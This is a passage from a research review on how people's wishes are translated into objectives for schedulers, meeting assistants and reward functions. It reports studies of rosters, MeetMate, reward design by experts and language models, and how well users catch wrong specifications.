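When the weights were supplied, every method that used a solver either found a best roster or failed completely, for example by breaking a hard rule. The near misses when the methods had to infer the weights therefore probably came from wrong weights. ASTOR's seven imperfect rosters were only 1 to 4 points worse than the best, whereas leaving a single position unfilled carries a 100-point penalty. ASTOR and three of the other methods also obeyed every hard rule in all 15 problems when they inferred the weights. This is much better than the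 solver-code results in *SCHEDBench*, though all the methods had trouble with these problems until the researchers raised the limit on the language model's reasoning.

The close agreement on weights is less impressive than it looks, because 1, 2 and 3 are the obvious numbers to give three steps on a scale. Goel and colleagues point out that other weights, such as 3, 14 and 86, would preserve the same order. With those weights, the penalty would be 86 for refusing Yuki's request and 31 for refusing her three colleagues' requests, so she would get Saturday off. The researchers who created the original problems chose the reference weights, and a language model wrote the new descriptions following a procedure that Goel and colleagues had designed. No nurse said what she meant by "strongly". The scores show that a language model can come close to a conventional scale, but not that the scale fits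 any particular ward.

### When a wish becomes a rule

The rosters were a small part of a collection of 355 problems, most of them about travel. ASTOR did best overall, solving 88.5% of the collection, compared with 84.8% for Chain-of-Experts. In 180 of the travel problems, the software had to classify something as a hard rule, a strong preference or a weak preference from the wording alone. ASTOR treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard rules, which did no harm in 11 cases. It treated 5 of 116 hard rules as preferences, which never led to a wrong answer.

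Turning a wish into a rule is harmless when the best plan would have met it anyway. Otherwise, the optimizer will give up any number of other wishes to satisfy the rule. On a short-staffed ward, banning night shifts for new nurses could give everyone else many more nights or make a roster impossible.

The researchers' reference answers depend on their own list of phrases, in which "must" and "avoid" signal a hard rule, "should" a strong preference, and "ideally" and "hope" a weak one. These conventions are sensible, but a head nurse who writes "avoid putting new nurses on nights" may well accept it in an emergency. Custom can also matter more than wording. At Yamanashi, the model treats most of the nurses' requests for particular shifts as hard constraints, which a system that relied on the word "request" or "prefers" would get wrong.

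ASTOR made other mistakes with ranked preferences. In one problem, a buyer had five equally important wishes for a laptop and wanted to use price only to break ties. The software added the price to the penalties for unmet wishes, so it picked a cheaper laptop that met three wishes over one that met four. In another problem, it misread "we would sooner run without" one thing than another and reversed the order of priority.

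*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool that also lets users type each rule and mark it as hard or soft themselves. An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to apply each rule, but users did not know what number to choose or what effect it would have. The new version translates hard rules into formal logic, then puts the translation back into ordinary words for the user to approve. A language model drafts three plans. A program checks them against the hard rules, and another language model gives each plan one to five stars for the soft ones. The tool can report that a plan breaks a hard rule but can't prevent it, because it has no optimizer that searches only among plans that obey the hard rules.

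In the first of two studies, 12 adults planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party and wrote their own rules. Each tried four versions of the tool, which allowed both hard and soft rules, only hard rules, only soft rules, or neither. They rated the version with both as significantly more useful and satisfying than the versions with only hard rules or neither. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the version with both and the one with only soft rules, but they needed fewer rounds of corrections when they had both. Five participants began with a soft rule and made it hard when the plan did not meet it.

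Calling a rule hard also raised expectations. Six participants were more frustrated when the tool misread a hard rule or overlooked a violation, and one called this "a deal breaker". The researchers compared 36 translated rules with their own translations and found mostly minor differences in wording, but four of the tool's translations had lost part of the logic. For example, one rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking, but the translation allowed the snack to be given at any point.

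In the second study, six professionals, including university administrators, an accountant and a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience, used the tool for a planning task from their own work. Five found it useful. They relied mainly on hard rules, such as budgets, deadlines and regulations, and often left the soft rules blank because these were harder to put into words. The rules came from people who knew what they wanted, unlike the instructions in the *ASTOR* experiment. But the study had no comparison version, and both studies measured people's opinions of the plans rather than how well the plans matched what people meant.

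A head nurse who marked nearly everything as hard would soon find that no roster could satisfy every hard rule. Nabeshima and colleagues report that this often happens because of absences and head nurses' own idealistic staffing requirements. Of the 50 test problems they generated to resemble the hospital's, 60% had no valid roster. In such cases, their software allows hard rules to be broken, but it ranks them above all the soft ones and keeps them in their usual order of priority. In the tests, staff preferences came first and daily staffing third, so the optimizer would leave a shift short of nurses rather than deny a single request. Marking both as hard doesn't show whether the head nurse would want that.

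## Office workers scheduling meetings through a chat assistant

Researchers or a language model wrote most of the descriptions in the roster experiments, but Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *I Want It That Way*, collected preferences from people arranging their own meetings. They then built MeetMate, a chat assistant that passes such preferences to an optimizer. The participants were US staff of a large technology company, about 70% of them managers or program managers, rather than frontline workers, and a badly timed meeting does far less harm than a missed call to a pregnant woman. But they knew what they wanted the meetings for and could say what was wrong with a suggested time.

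### A week of scheduling requests

For one week, 64 people kept a diary of the meetings they scheduled. For each meeting, they first typed a request as if to a chat assistant, though no assistant replied. They then entered the details in an ordinary calendar program and wrote down up to five preferences in response to the times it suggested. They also noted any relevant facts that were missing from their calendars. The diaries covered 114 meetings and 211 preferences.

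Of the first requests, 57% lacked a duration, 28% a time frame, and 4% a list of attendees. Such omissions are easy to fix because people know how long a meeting should last and will say so when asked. MeetMate collects these details in a form before the chat begins.

The preferences were harder to anticipate. Just over half were about the time of day or the day of the week, but people phrased them in many ways and had many reasons for them. One person had to finish before picking up a child, and another needed a day to prepare. Others wanted a break between meetings or said whose attendance mattered most.

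Calendars rarely contained this information, such as a trip to collect a child, or whether a blocked hour in a colleague's calendar was a real meeting or time set aside for work. One person knew that a colleague's official working hours were wrong. Lawless and colleagues argue that no menu could cover all of this, which is a good reason to let people type.

### Preferences that appear with a proposal

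Lawless and colleagues use the term preference construction for judging a suggestion and then expressing a new preference. The idea comes from psychology, where studies have found that people often form preferences while making a decision instead of consulting a list they already have in mind.

In a later trial of MeetMate, one participant repeatedly said they wanted the earliest time when all required attendees were free, but near the end they rejected a 5:30 p.m. meeting on a day when they had started work at 7 a.m. Another participant wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of meetings, but would give it up if the rest of the day was free or if they only had to listen in one of those meetings.

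The first participant may always have disliked late meetings and not thought to mention it, in which case asking for the latest acceptable time would have revealed the preference. Or the participant may have had no firm view until a late meeting became a real possibility. Then the choice and order of suggestions could influence what the participant ends up wanting, and researchers couldn't write a correct reference objective in advance. The interviews don't show which explanation is right.

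Conversation helps with both problems, at least in simulations. In the school timetable experiment by Drossman and colleagues, some simulated principals and parents spoke vaguely and others gave numbers and limits. The vague ones reached their best timetable in 57% of conversations, compared with 16% when they could send only one message. The precise ones reached theirs in 73% of conversations, compared with 18% with one message. When instructed to put everything into the single message, the vague ones still succeeded only 19% of the time and the precise ones 34%. Precise language alone therefore didn't make up for the lack of a chance to react to a proposal.

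Software also has to stop asking questions at the right time. Ge and colleagues found that their method, which keeps a list of open gaps, stopped too early in 41% of runs when it asked free-form questions. Proposing a meeting time gives some protection against this, because a person who sees a meeting at 5:30 can object even if the software never asked about evenings.

### How MeetMate chooses a time

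MeetMate receives each attendee's free and busy times, but not what their other meetings are about. It first suggests a time that suits as many attendees as possible. The organizer can accept this time or reply in the chat.

A language model manages a ranked list of constraints. After each message, the model reads the conversation and the current list, then adds a constraint, deletes one, changes a constraint's rank, replies to the organizer, or requests a new suggestion. If the organizer asks about Thursday and then types "never mind", the model can delete the Thursday constraint.

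Before the software adds a constraint, another prompt checks whether the available data can express it. A request for a conference room fails because MeetMate has no information about room bookings. "Before I leave for vacation" fails until the organizer gives a date, which the manager can ask for. The Decision-Language Model for calls to mothers did not have this check.

If the request passes, a language model writes a short Python function that returns 1 for times that satisfy the constraint and 0 for times that don't. The optimizer then gives each possible time t a score:

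score(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the functions and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The optimizer suggests the time with the highest score. There are so few possible times that it can try them all.

The software derives the weights from the ranked list, so the organizer doesn't have to choose them. Each constraint outweighs all those below it combined, as in the Yamanashi rosters. Lawless and colleagues state this rule but don't give the numbers. With three constraints, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would work, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If the weights were 3, 2 and 1, the second and third constraints together would tie with the first.

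Suppose Maya is arranging a team meeting and only two times are possible. Her colleagues Anton and Jennifer are both busy at 10:00, but everyone is free at 14:00. The three constraints are that the meeting is before 11:00, that Anton can attend, and that Jennifer can attend.

| Time | Score if "before 11:00" ranks first | Score if "before 11:00" ranks last |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00, without Anton and Jennifer | 4 | 1 |
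| 14:00, with both | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Maya's wording determines how the language model ranks her constraints. In one published example, the model put a constraint first when the user wrote "need" but fourth when the user wrote "if possible". If Maya writes that she needs to meet before 11:00, the meeting takes place without Anton and Jennifer, but both can come if she writes "if possible" instead. As with ranked preferences in a roster, the number of people affected makes no difference.

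Even the top constraint is soft. If there is no time before 11:00, MeetMate suggests a later one and adds a sentence about what the suggestion does and doesn't satisfy, such as "Anton cannot attend". Maya can reply that Anton must be there, and the manager will move that constraint to the top of the list. But she can't see the list, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness.

### Tests of the translation

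Lawless and colleagues tested two parts of the system with GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the results reflect what models could do in 2023. They took the preferences from the diaries, changed details such as names and days, and applied them to meetings at an invented company with 32 employees.

The first test measured how often the software correctly judged whether its data could support a request. With an extra step that shortened each request, GPT-3 was right in 82% of cases and GPT-4 in 80%. Without that step, the figures were 78% and 73%. The researchers don't break down the errors by type. A wrong refusal is annoying but visible to the user, whereas wrongly accepting a request can lead to code based on a guess.

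In the second test, which covered the code, 91% to 97% of the functions ran. For those that did, precision was 94% to 96%, so about one in 20 of the meeting times the code accepted did not satisfy the preference. Recall was 86% to 94%, so the code wrongly ruled out 6% to 14% of suitable times.

Recall was lowest without the shortening step. The researchers had noticed that the models performed poorly on long sentences that included reasons. A human assistant told that a meeting must end before school pick-up can infer that a call from the car won't work either, but for these models the explanation mostly made the task harder.

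The preferences came from real people, but software engineers wrote the reference version of each objective function, and a different engineer checked it. Nobody asked the diary writers what time they meant by the start of the afternoon.

### Ten users and fourteen errors

Ten people from the diary study then used MeetMate, running on GPT-3, in one-hour sessions in which they played employees of an invented company. The researchers supplied the wishes for the first two tasks, and participants could bring their own to the other two, one of which was optional. The researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, for example by including a wish to meet on a sunny day. They report no success rate because the sessions were meant to generate design ideas.

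Participants generally found it easy to express their wishes, and seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once. The researchers counted 14 errors by the language model.

| Part of the system | Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code writer | Wrong logic | 6 | "After 11am" became before 11 |
| Code writer | Definition differs from the user's | 2 | "Afternoon" covered any meeting ending at noon or later, but the user meant starting after 1 p.m. |
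| Data check | Wrong verdict | 3 | It rejected "2-3pm this week because its sunny" for lack of weather data, though the user had supplied the weather |
| List manager | Wrong action | 1 | Asked to move the meeting to ten minutes past the hour, it raised an attendee's rank |
| List manager | Part of the request ignored | 2 | It made two people optional but ignored "next calendar day" |

Current models would probably avoid most of the logic errors, since they rarely reverse an inequality in a one-line function. The disagreement about "afternoon" could easily recur, because both definitions are reasonable.

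Participants couldn't see the code or the list, so they had trouble correcting mistakes. When a request had no effect, they couldn't tell whether the software had misinterpreted it or couldn't carry it out. One person complained of having to write the same preference four different ways. Another wanted to move a suggested meeting from 2:45 to 3:00, but MeetMate searched the whole calendar again and suggested 11:00 a.m. Several found the back-and-forth inefficient and would have preferred a form for fixed facts such as working hours and required attendees.

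### Later assistants

More recent systems keep the same division of labour. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) supports this approach, finding that language models were unreliable at solving preference problems themselves but effective at translating them into code for a solver.

In *LAPPI*, Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested a travel planner on 12 people, who planned day trips around their own wishes in cities they had never visited. Each person used two versions of the planner and, for comparison, their choice of Google Maps, web search and ChatGPT. In the new system, GPT-4 suggests sights, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the user's description, and estimates how long a visit takes. A solver then finds the best route within the user's time limit.

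Participants found planning easier and more efficient with the new system and were more confident in the result, but they didn't rate its plans as reflecting their preferences significantly better than the plans they had made with ordinary tools. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because every plan from the solver kept to the time limit, while four of the 12 made with ordinary tools exceeded it. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in how well the plans matched their preferences. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a user's confidence as proof that the software has understood them.

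One of the travellers wanted to know why the planner had left out certain places, and MeetMate's users had similar questions about dates. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions like these. It calculates the smallest sets of goals that can't all be met together, and a language model puts the result into words. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to cancel the match. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a feature that suggests some.

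Another improvement is to tell users how the software has interpreted their words. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) does this for decisions with conflicting goals, such as making food deliveries both cheap and fast. In a sample conversation, the user asks for a balance between the two. The assistant says it has weighted each at 50% and offers a plan that costs €9,000, with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user asks for about 30 minutes and gets a plan that averages 34 minutes and costs €25,000. That is too expensive, so the user asks for something in between. The assistant searches only the range between the two plans and finds one that averages 35 minutes and costs €14,000. The user doesn't have to specify any weights, but can object if 50% isn't what they meant by balance.

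Ceyhan tested the system mainly with a language model playing the decision-maker. The model had no access to its own scoring formula and could only get a score for each plan it had seen. This is closer to preference construction than the school timetable experiment, although the formula was fixed from the start in both. ParetoChat needed fewer proposals than older interactive methods, but its results varied more in quality. In a trial on past courier assignments, it still mistranslated some preferences.

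MeetMate's code writer can express almost any wish about time, so it can also make mistakes that the user never sees. Drossman and colleagues compared an assistant that wrote code with one that could only use four fixed operations, such as setting a school's start time or changing a weight. The restricted assistant found the best timetable in 65% of conversations, and the code-writing assistant did in 55%. In one conversation, the code-writing assistant offered to leave some schools without a start time, and did so when the simulated principal agreed. Fixed operations prevent such errors but allow only requests that the designers expected, which the diaries suggest would be a serious restriction for meetings.

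Half of MeetMate's users also wanted it to learn from their past behaviour so they wouldn't have to repeat themselves. *PEARL* (2026) tested language models with a long series of conflicts in simulated calendars, and found that they often made mistakes in working out and remembering a user's priorities. It proposes a training method that is meant to reduce these errors. But Kuroki and colleagues noticed in early trials that people's wishes changed as they planned, and that relying too much on old preferences could work against the current ones. It would also be hard to learn from the participant who wanted a break after two hours of meetings, except on certain days.

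### The other people at the meeting

MeetMate takes instructions only from the organizer, and those instructions apply to everyone invited. The other attendees appear in the objective only as free or busy. A colleague who started work at 7 a.m. and has nothing in her calendar at 5:30 p.m. counts as available. The participant who objected to a meeting at that hour was the organizer and so could reject it.

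Keeping calendar details private protects attendees, but it also hides why they blocked off time, so an organizer may guess. The diary writer who wondered whether a colleague's blocked time was a real meeting might have been willing to book over it if the colleague had set it aside for work. If the organizer types that this is fine, the software has no information from the colleague that could contradict it.

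Lawless and colleagues chose this design partly because ordinary calendar programs work the same way, and organizers usually have more say over the time. Participants in both studies wanted a way to ask attendees about their preferences. The researchers point out that a system for several people would have to decide how much each person's wishes count, wait for slow replies, and avoid revealing private details.

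*CalBench* (2026) tests a setup where each person has their own assistant, with access to that person's calendar and preferences. No assistant can see everything or impose a time, so the assistants have to negotiate and decide how much to reveal. This gives attendees a say in choosing the time, which MeetMate doesn't. A colleague who dislikes the time chosen with MeetMate can still decline the invitation, though that may be difficult if the organizer is her manager.

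## Telling a learning agent what to want: experiments with reward writers

An organizer can reject a bad meeting time as soon as it appears, but a reward function that governs hundreds of decisions in a row is harder to judge because the rewards add up over time and can favour behaviour that nobody expected. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns a policy by trying actions and seeing how much reward they bring.

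### How well specialists do

Non-experts who set an agent's goals should be compared with specialists, who also make many mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to teach an agent a simple game. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to keep it fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers set and explained the aim, so participants only had to translate it into a reward function.

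Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in some layouts the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for the game. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

| State of the agent | Reward that matches the aim | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
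| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The participant's numbers rank the states sensibly, from worst to best, but they can still make never eating the best policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent always becomes thirsty ten steps after its last drink. If the food is three steps away, the agent can walk there, eat for seven steps and walk back. This earns 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 8.35 points in 13 steps, or 0.64 per step. Staying by the water earns 0.5 per step, so the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has time for only one meal, and the trip earns 9 × 0.5 + 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 5.05 points in 19 steps, or 0.27 per step. The best policy is then to stay by the water.

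Booth and colleagues traced most of these mistakes to the habit of setting rewards by judging how good each state was. While thinking aloud, 83% of participants did this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Earlier research had found the same habit in people without training. Almost all participants (97%) also rewarded intermediate steps such as drinking, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward that matched the aim. They were rewarding a means to the end, like the health worker who asks for calls to the women most at risk.

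The study also found that many participants overfitted their rewards, meaning they tailored a reward so closely to one learning algorithm or its settings that it worked badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Each had discarded a reward that did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 over all of training with one of these algorithms, while the submitted reward scored about 1,000.

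A computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions gave a similar result. Changing how much later points counted, or how fast the agent learned, almost completely reshuffled the ranking of the rewards. Someone who sees an agent misbehave may therefore be unable to tell whether the reward is wrong or the agent has learned badly. This problem is less serious with a solver that can prove its answer is the best for the formula.

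The experiment covered only one small game, required participants to write numbers instead of sentences, and had no untrained participants for comparison. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, did test people who weren't AI experts, and found that they could specify and interpret reward functions as well as they could goals, such as a state the agent should reach, though they strongly preferred goals. The study didn't compare these participants with specialists, so it doesn't show whether, or how far, non-experts lag behind.

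### Why a sensible reward can fail

Mechergui and Sreedharan use the two switches to illustrate Expectation Alignment, a general account of such failures. In this account, a person starts with expectations, which in the simplest case are states the agent should reach or avoid. The person then chooses a reward function whose best policies, as far as they can tell, would meet all these expectations.

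The reward is misspecified if an optimal policy still breaks one of them. This can happen in two main ways. The person may be mistaken about the agent or its surroundings, like the supervisor who mixed up the switches. Or they may know the facts but fail to foresee which policy will earn the most reward, like the participants whose agents never ate.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also developed a method that infers the expectations behind a reward and asks questions where necessary. Suppose a head nurse wants a robot to bring medicine to her ward, and rewards it for arriving quickly. She believes the main corridor is the only route, but the robot could also take a shorter one through an isolation room or a slightly longer one through the staff kitchen. She didn't tell it to keep out of the isolation room because she thought it couldn't get in.

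The software first works out which routes would be best if the nurse's beliefs were true. She must find every place on those routes acceptable, or she would have chosen a different reward. Any place that none of these routes visits might be forbidden, and any place that all of them visit might be part of the goal. The software then looks for a real route that visits every place that might be part of the goal and avoids every place that might be forbidden. The corridor route qualifies, so the robot takes it without asking any questions, even though going through the isolation room would be faster.

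If building work closes the corridor, no route qualifies and the software has to ask questions such as "do I need to visit the corridor?" and "do I need to avoid the kitchen?" If the nurse answers no to both, the robot goes through the kitchen. If she rules out the kitchen and the isolation room, the software reports that it can't meet her expectations.

In tests on simulated grids, with no human participants, the method asked between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid. A simplified version of an older method, which treats the written reward as a clue to a single true reward and asks no questions, broke between about one and six expectations on average. The new method broke none, but it received the user's mistaken beliefs in advance, and a program looked up the correct answers to its questions.

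The main version also assumes that the person correctly predicts the best policy given what they believe, so it addresses wrong beliefs but not the lack of foresight that Booth and colleagues observed. An extension allows for some errors in planning.

### Rewards written as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write the rewards instead, and the Decision-Language Model for calls to mothers later adapted this approach. GPT-4 receives a description of a task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the available measurements. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as short programs, and the software trains a simulated robot with each. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. A full run of five rounds tries 80 candidates, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants tried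 about four each.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human specialists on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the researchers kept the training settings that had been tuned for the human-written rewards.

But Eureka chose between candidate rewards using a success score that came with each task, such as whether the robot had handed over an object. The task descriptions came from the same sources where possible, so nobody was judging an instruction they had written. The experiment shows that a language model can find a good reward when someone has already defined success in a formula, but a head nurse who wants a fair roster doesn't have one.

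### Ten people judge their own negotiators

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lets users define success with examples instead of a formula. GPT-3 reads an account of what the agent did and answers whether it fits the user's aim. The agent gets a reward only if the answer is yes.

In a pilot study, ten users chose a negotiating style for an agent called Alice, which bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls. They could invent a style or pick one from a list, without seeing the researchers' definitions. Their choices included "polite", "considerate", "stubborn" and "ambitious". Each user picked three of ten sample negotiations, marked whether Alice had shown the style in each, and briefly explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the answers reversed.

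The users then watched both agents negotiate and rated how well each matched the chosen style, from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the reversed one 1.56. The users judged the agents against their own aims, with no reference objective. The result shows that three explained examples can point an agent in the right direction. However, an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline, and an ordinary negotiator would have been a more informative one. The ratings also covered only style, not whether the users would have accepted the deals.

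Kwon and colleagues wrote the objectives themselves for their other tests. In one, the agent had to accept or reject a share of some money according to a simulated user's idea of fairness. GPT-3 judged most offers correctly after a single example with an explanation, but accuracy fell by about 32% on average without the explanation. In MeetMate, by contrast, users' reasons tended to confuse GPT-3, perhaps because MeetMate had to turn a sentence into code, whereas in Kwon's test GPT-3 only had to judge one case at a time.

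### Viewers judge somebody else's instruction

Some instructions concern the order of events. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot that should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. An ordinary, "flat" reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, no flat reward can express this rule.

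The method uses two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one, so it can encourage delivering the same type of supply again. The other scores how the robot carries out that subtask, for example by penalizing it for entering a dangerous area while carrying supplies. GPT-4o writes both from a plain-language description. When it had to write a flat reward for the rescue task, it often used a nonexistent variable for the previous delivery. The software rejected such programs, which is safer than quietly substituting something else.

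Thirty non-experts watched videos of the resulting behaviour and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched a written specification. Half saw the rescue task, and the other half saw an agent that had to make a salad, chopping the ingredients in a given order.

| What viewers rated | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing one type of supply before the next | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue instructions overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
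| Chopping in the right order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

These are large differences, and the viewers didn't know which method had produced which video. But the researchers, not the viewers, had written the instructions. They had also written the reference rewards used in the automatic tests, and the ratings included only agents that completed the task.

The comparison also favored the two-level method somewhat, because its instructions came already divided into what to do next and how to do it, while the flat method received them as a single description. A health worker would be unlikely to divide her request this way. If the recorded state included the last delivery, a flat reward could express the rescue rule, although GPT-4o might still write it badly. In the salad task, a flat reward could in principle express the chopping order, but only one candidate did so successfully.

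In the salad task, 93% of the agents trained with two-level rewards got full marks under the reference reward, but only 71% got a perfect rating from every viewer. A single strict viewer could keep an agent out of the 71%, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the reference reward was wrong.

### When the description comes from the answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, examined whether more detailed descriptions lead to better rewards. They used simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two reference objectives for each. Language models wrote two descriptions of every objective. For the "privileged" description, the model had the reference code and could state exact trade-offs, for example that having one more percentage point of the population critically ill is as bad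 as the strictest lockdown. For the "realistic" one, it worked from a summary and wrote what the researchers thought a careful person might, such as advice to balance public health against the cost of restrictions.

In the simplest method, a language model turns the description directly into a reward function. The researchers' system, EARS, adds two stages. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the rules. The system then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features. Another language model reads the description and picks the better outcome in each pair, and the system calculates feature weights that fit these choices.

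The researchers scored each reward by using it to rank 500 simulated runs and comparing that ranking with the reference ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table covers four of the six objectives.

| Objective | Realistic, direct | Realistic, EARS | Privileged, direct | Privileged, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
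| Lockdowns, with no extra penalty for tightening early | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Extra detail didn't reliably help. With the direct method, the privileged description did better than the realistic one on two of these objectives and worse on the other two. Each score is an average of only three attempts, so small differences mean little. For the first insulin objective, comparing outcomes mattered much more than extra detail, raising the score from 0.27 to 0.85 with the same realistic description.

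No method did well on the remaining two objectives when given only a description. For the other lockdown objective, EARS scored 0.32 with the privileged description. A version of EARS scored 0.73 when the reference objective itself picked the better outcomes, so the problem was largely in translating the formula into words and back.

That objective is also strange. If nobody is infected, tightening the rules by one level loses 10 points, the same as having the entire population critically ill for one step. In the realistic description, this becomes advice to be "very hesitant" to add restrictions when infections are low. No reader could work out the penalty from those words, and few officials would agree with it, so a low score here doesn't show that the language model misunderstood what a sensible person would mean.

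Nobody in this experiment judged an instruction, their own or someone else's. Both kinds of description came from the reference objective, so the aim was complete before anyone put it into words. Even the realistic descriptions may be more thorough than what a busy official would write, since they cover what to seek, what to avoid and how to balance the two.

With EARS, a person could choose between the outcomes instead of naming weights. But when the reference objective made the choices, the researchers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than an official would have time for. If a language model makes the choices, it has to settle trade-offs that the description leaves open. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a study with experts in each field, partly because people may struggle to compare outcomes that could never happen.

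Some newer experiments do ask people, but still supply the goal. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee across a table, and the researchers told them the four objectives: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, and away from people. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants saw three examples of behaviour chosen using the reference reward, then, for each of two tasks, answered ten questions about which behaviour was better. Supplying the goal lets researchers measure how well a robot has learned it. But a participant who wanted the robot to carry the mug high, out of a toddler's reach, would have had to put that preference aside.

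## Whether people notice a wrong specification

Many of the systems described so far rely on their users to catch mistakes by approving a restated rule, reading a chart or rejecting a suggested meeting time. This works only if people notice when a specification is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that people often approve plausible text without noticing its faults, and that they are more likely to notice them when they see concrete results.

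### Cancer researchers who let a model write the specification

For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked for eight months with nine people from seven cancer research teams. Three were senior clinical researchers, four were doctors in advanced training, and two were data analysts. Most teams wanted to turn the notes of a thousand or more patients into a table, with details such as the stage of each patient's cancer. A language model reads the notes and fills in the table, following a specification of what to look for. Although this process has no optimizer, the participants were in much the same position as a head nurse, because they knew their subject well and had to give the software an exact version of what they had in mind.

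In the researchers' tool, Libretto, a specification consists of an instruction, a description of the fields to fill in, and invented examples with the right answers. Writing all three took too long, so the researchers added a button that has GPT-5 mini write the specification from a request in ordinary words. One participant asked for the status of two genetic markers and got a specification that worked immediately. Another asked for tumour information and got more than 300 entries for one patient, most of them redundant.

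The participants defined 14 tasks and had difficulties with 12 of them. Some of these difficulties had little to do with the specification, such as when doctors had never written down the relevant facts. But cancer stage, which one participant had expected to be simple, was among the hardest things to specify. A patient's stage can change over time, and different kinds of doctor describe it differently.

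Participants rarely corrected what the model had written. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, they made no major edits even when a specification didn't match their goals. This was partly because the model repeated the same instructions in all three parts, so correcting one part left the other two unchanged. The participant who discovered this gave up editing and used only the button. The same participant didn't understand some parts and "started eyeballing it just to make sure it looked, like, reasonable".

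The researchers then showed participants a different format, a structured list of the variables to extract. Participants found it helpful for seeing what a specification should contain, but they expected to have the model fill it in too. "I like that it decides for me," one said. The list was closer to how they thought about the task, but it was less flexible and took more effort. Neither format gave them real control. They often needed to talk to a data scientist before they could tell the software what to change, and some tasks, such as detecting whether a cancer had returned, remained unsolved.

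Participants were much better at finding faults in the results. Libretto links each entry to the passage it came from, which made checking easy. One participant saw two conflicting entries from the same pathology report and knew at once which section of the report to trust.

Participants also knew which patients would make good tests. One wanted to see the output for somebody whose cancer had gone from stage 2 to stage 4, but Libretto had no way to search for such a patient. Another described checking prompts on five patients at a time and then running 100 once the results looked right. Suppose a specification fails only for patients whose stage has changed, and they make up one in 20. Testing any one of them would reveal the problem, but five patients chosen at random would include none of them 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the run of 100 would then contain about five errors.

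The study was small, and its participants could become co-authors of the paper. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so they have no figure for how often participants missed a wrong specification.

### Rating a goal that software inferred

*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents software that offers help without being asked. A language model looks at a screenshot of the user's work and proposes objectives, such as "clarify the abstract's research contribution", each with a short description and a weight from 1 to 10. The software then generates several candidate outputs to help the user, such as feedback on a draft, and a second model picks the one that best fits the objective.

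In the larger of two experiments, 205 people each uploaded two screenshots of tasks they might want help with. They rated the accuracy of the highest-weighted objective on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.92, and people called the objective "accurate" or "very accurate" in 76.6% of cases. For each task, they also chose the most important goal from three inferred ones, shown in random order, or typed their own.

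| Goal chosen as most important | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Inferred objective with the highest weight | 42.9% |
| Second inferred objective | 29.5% |
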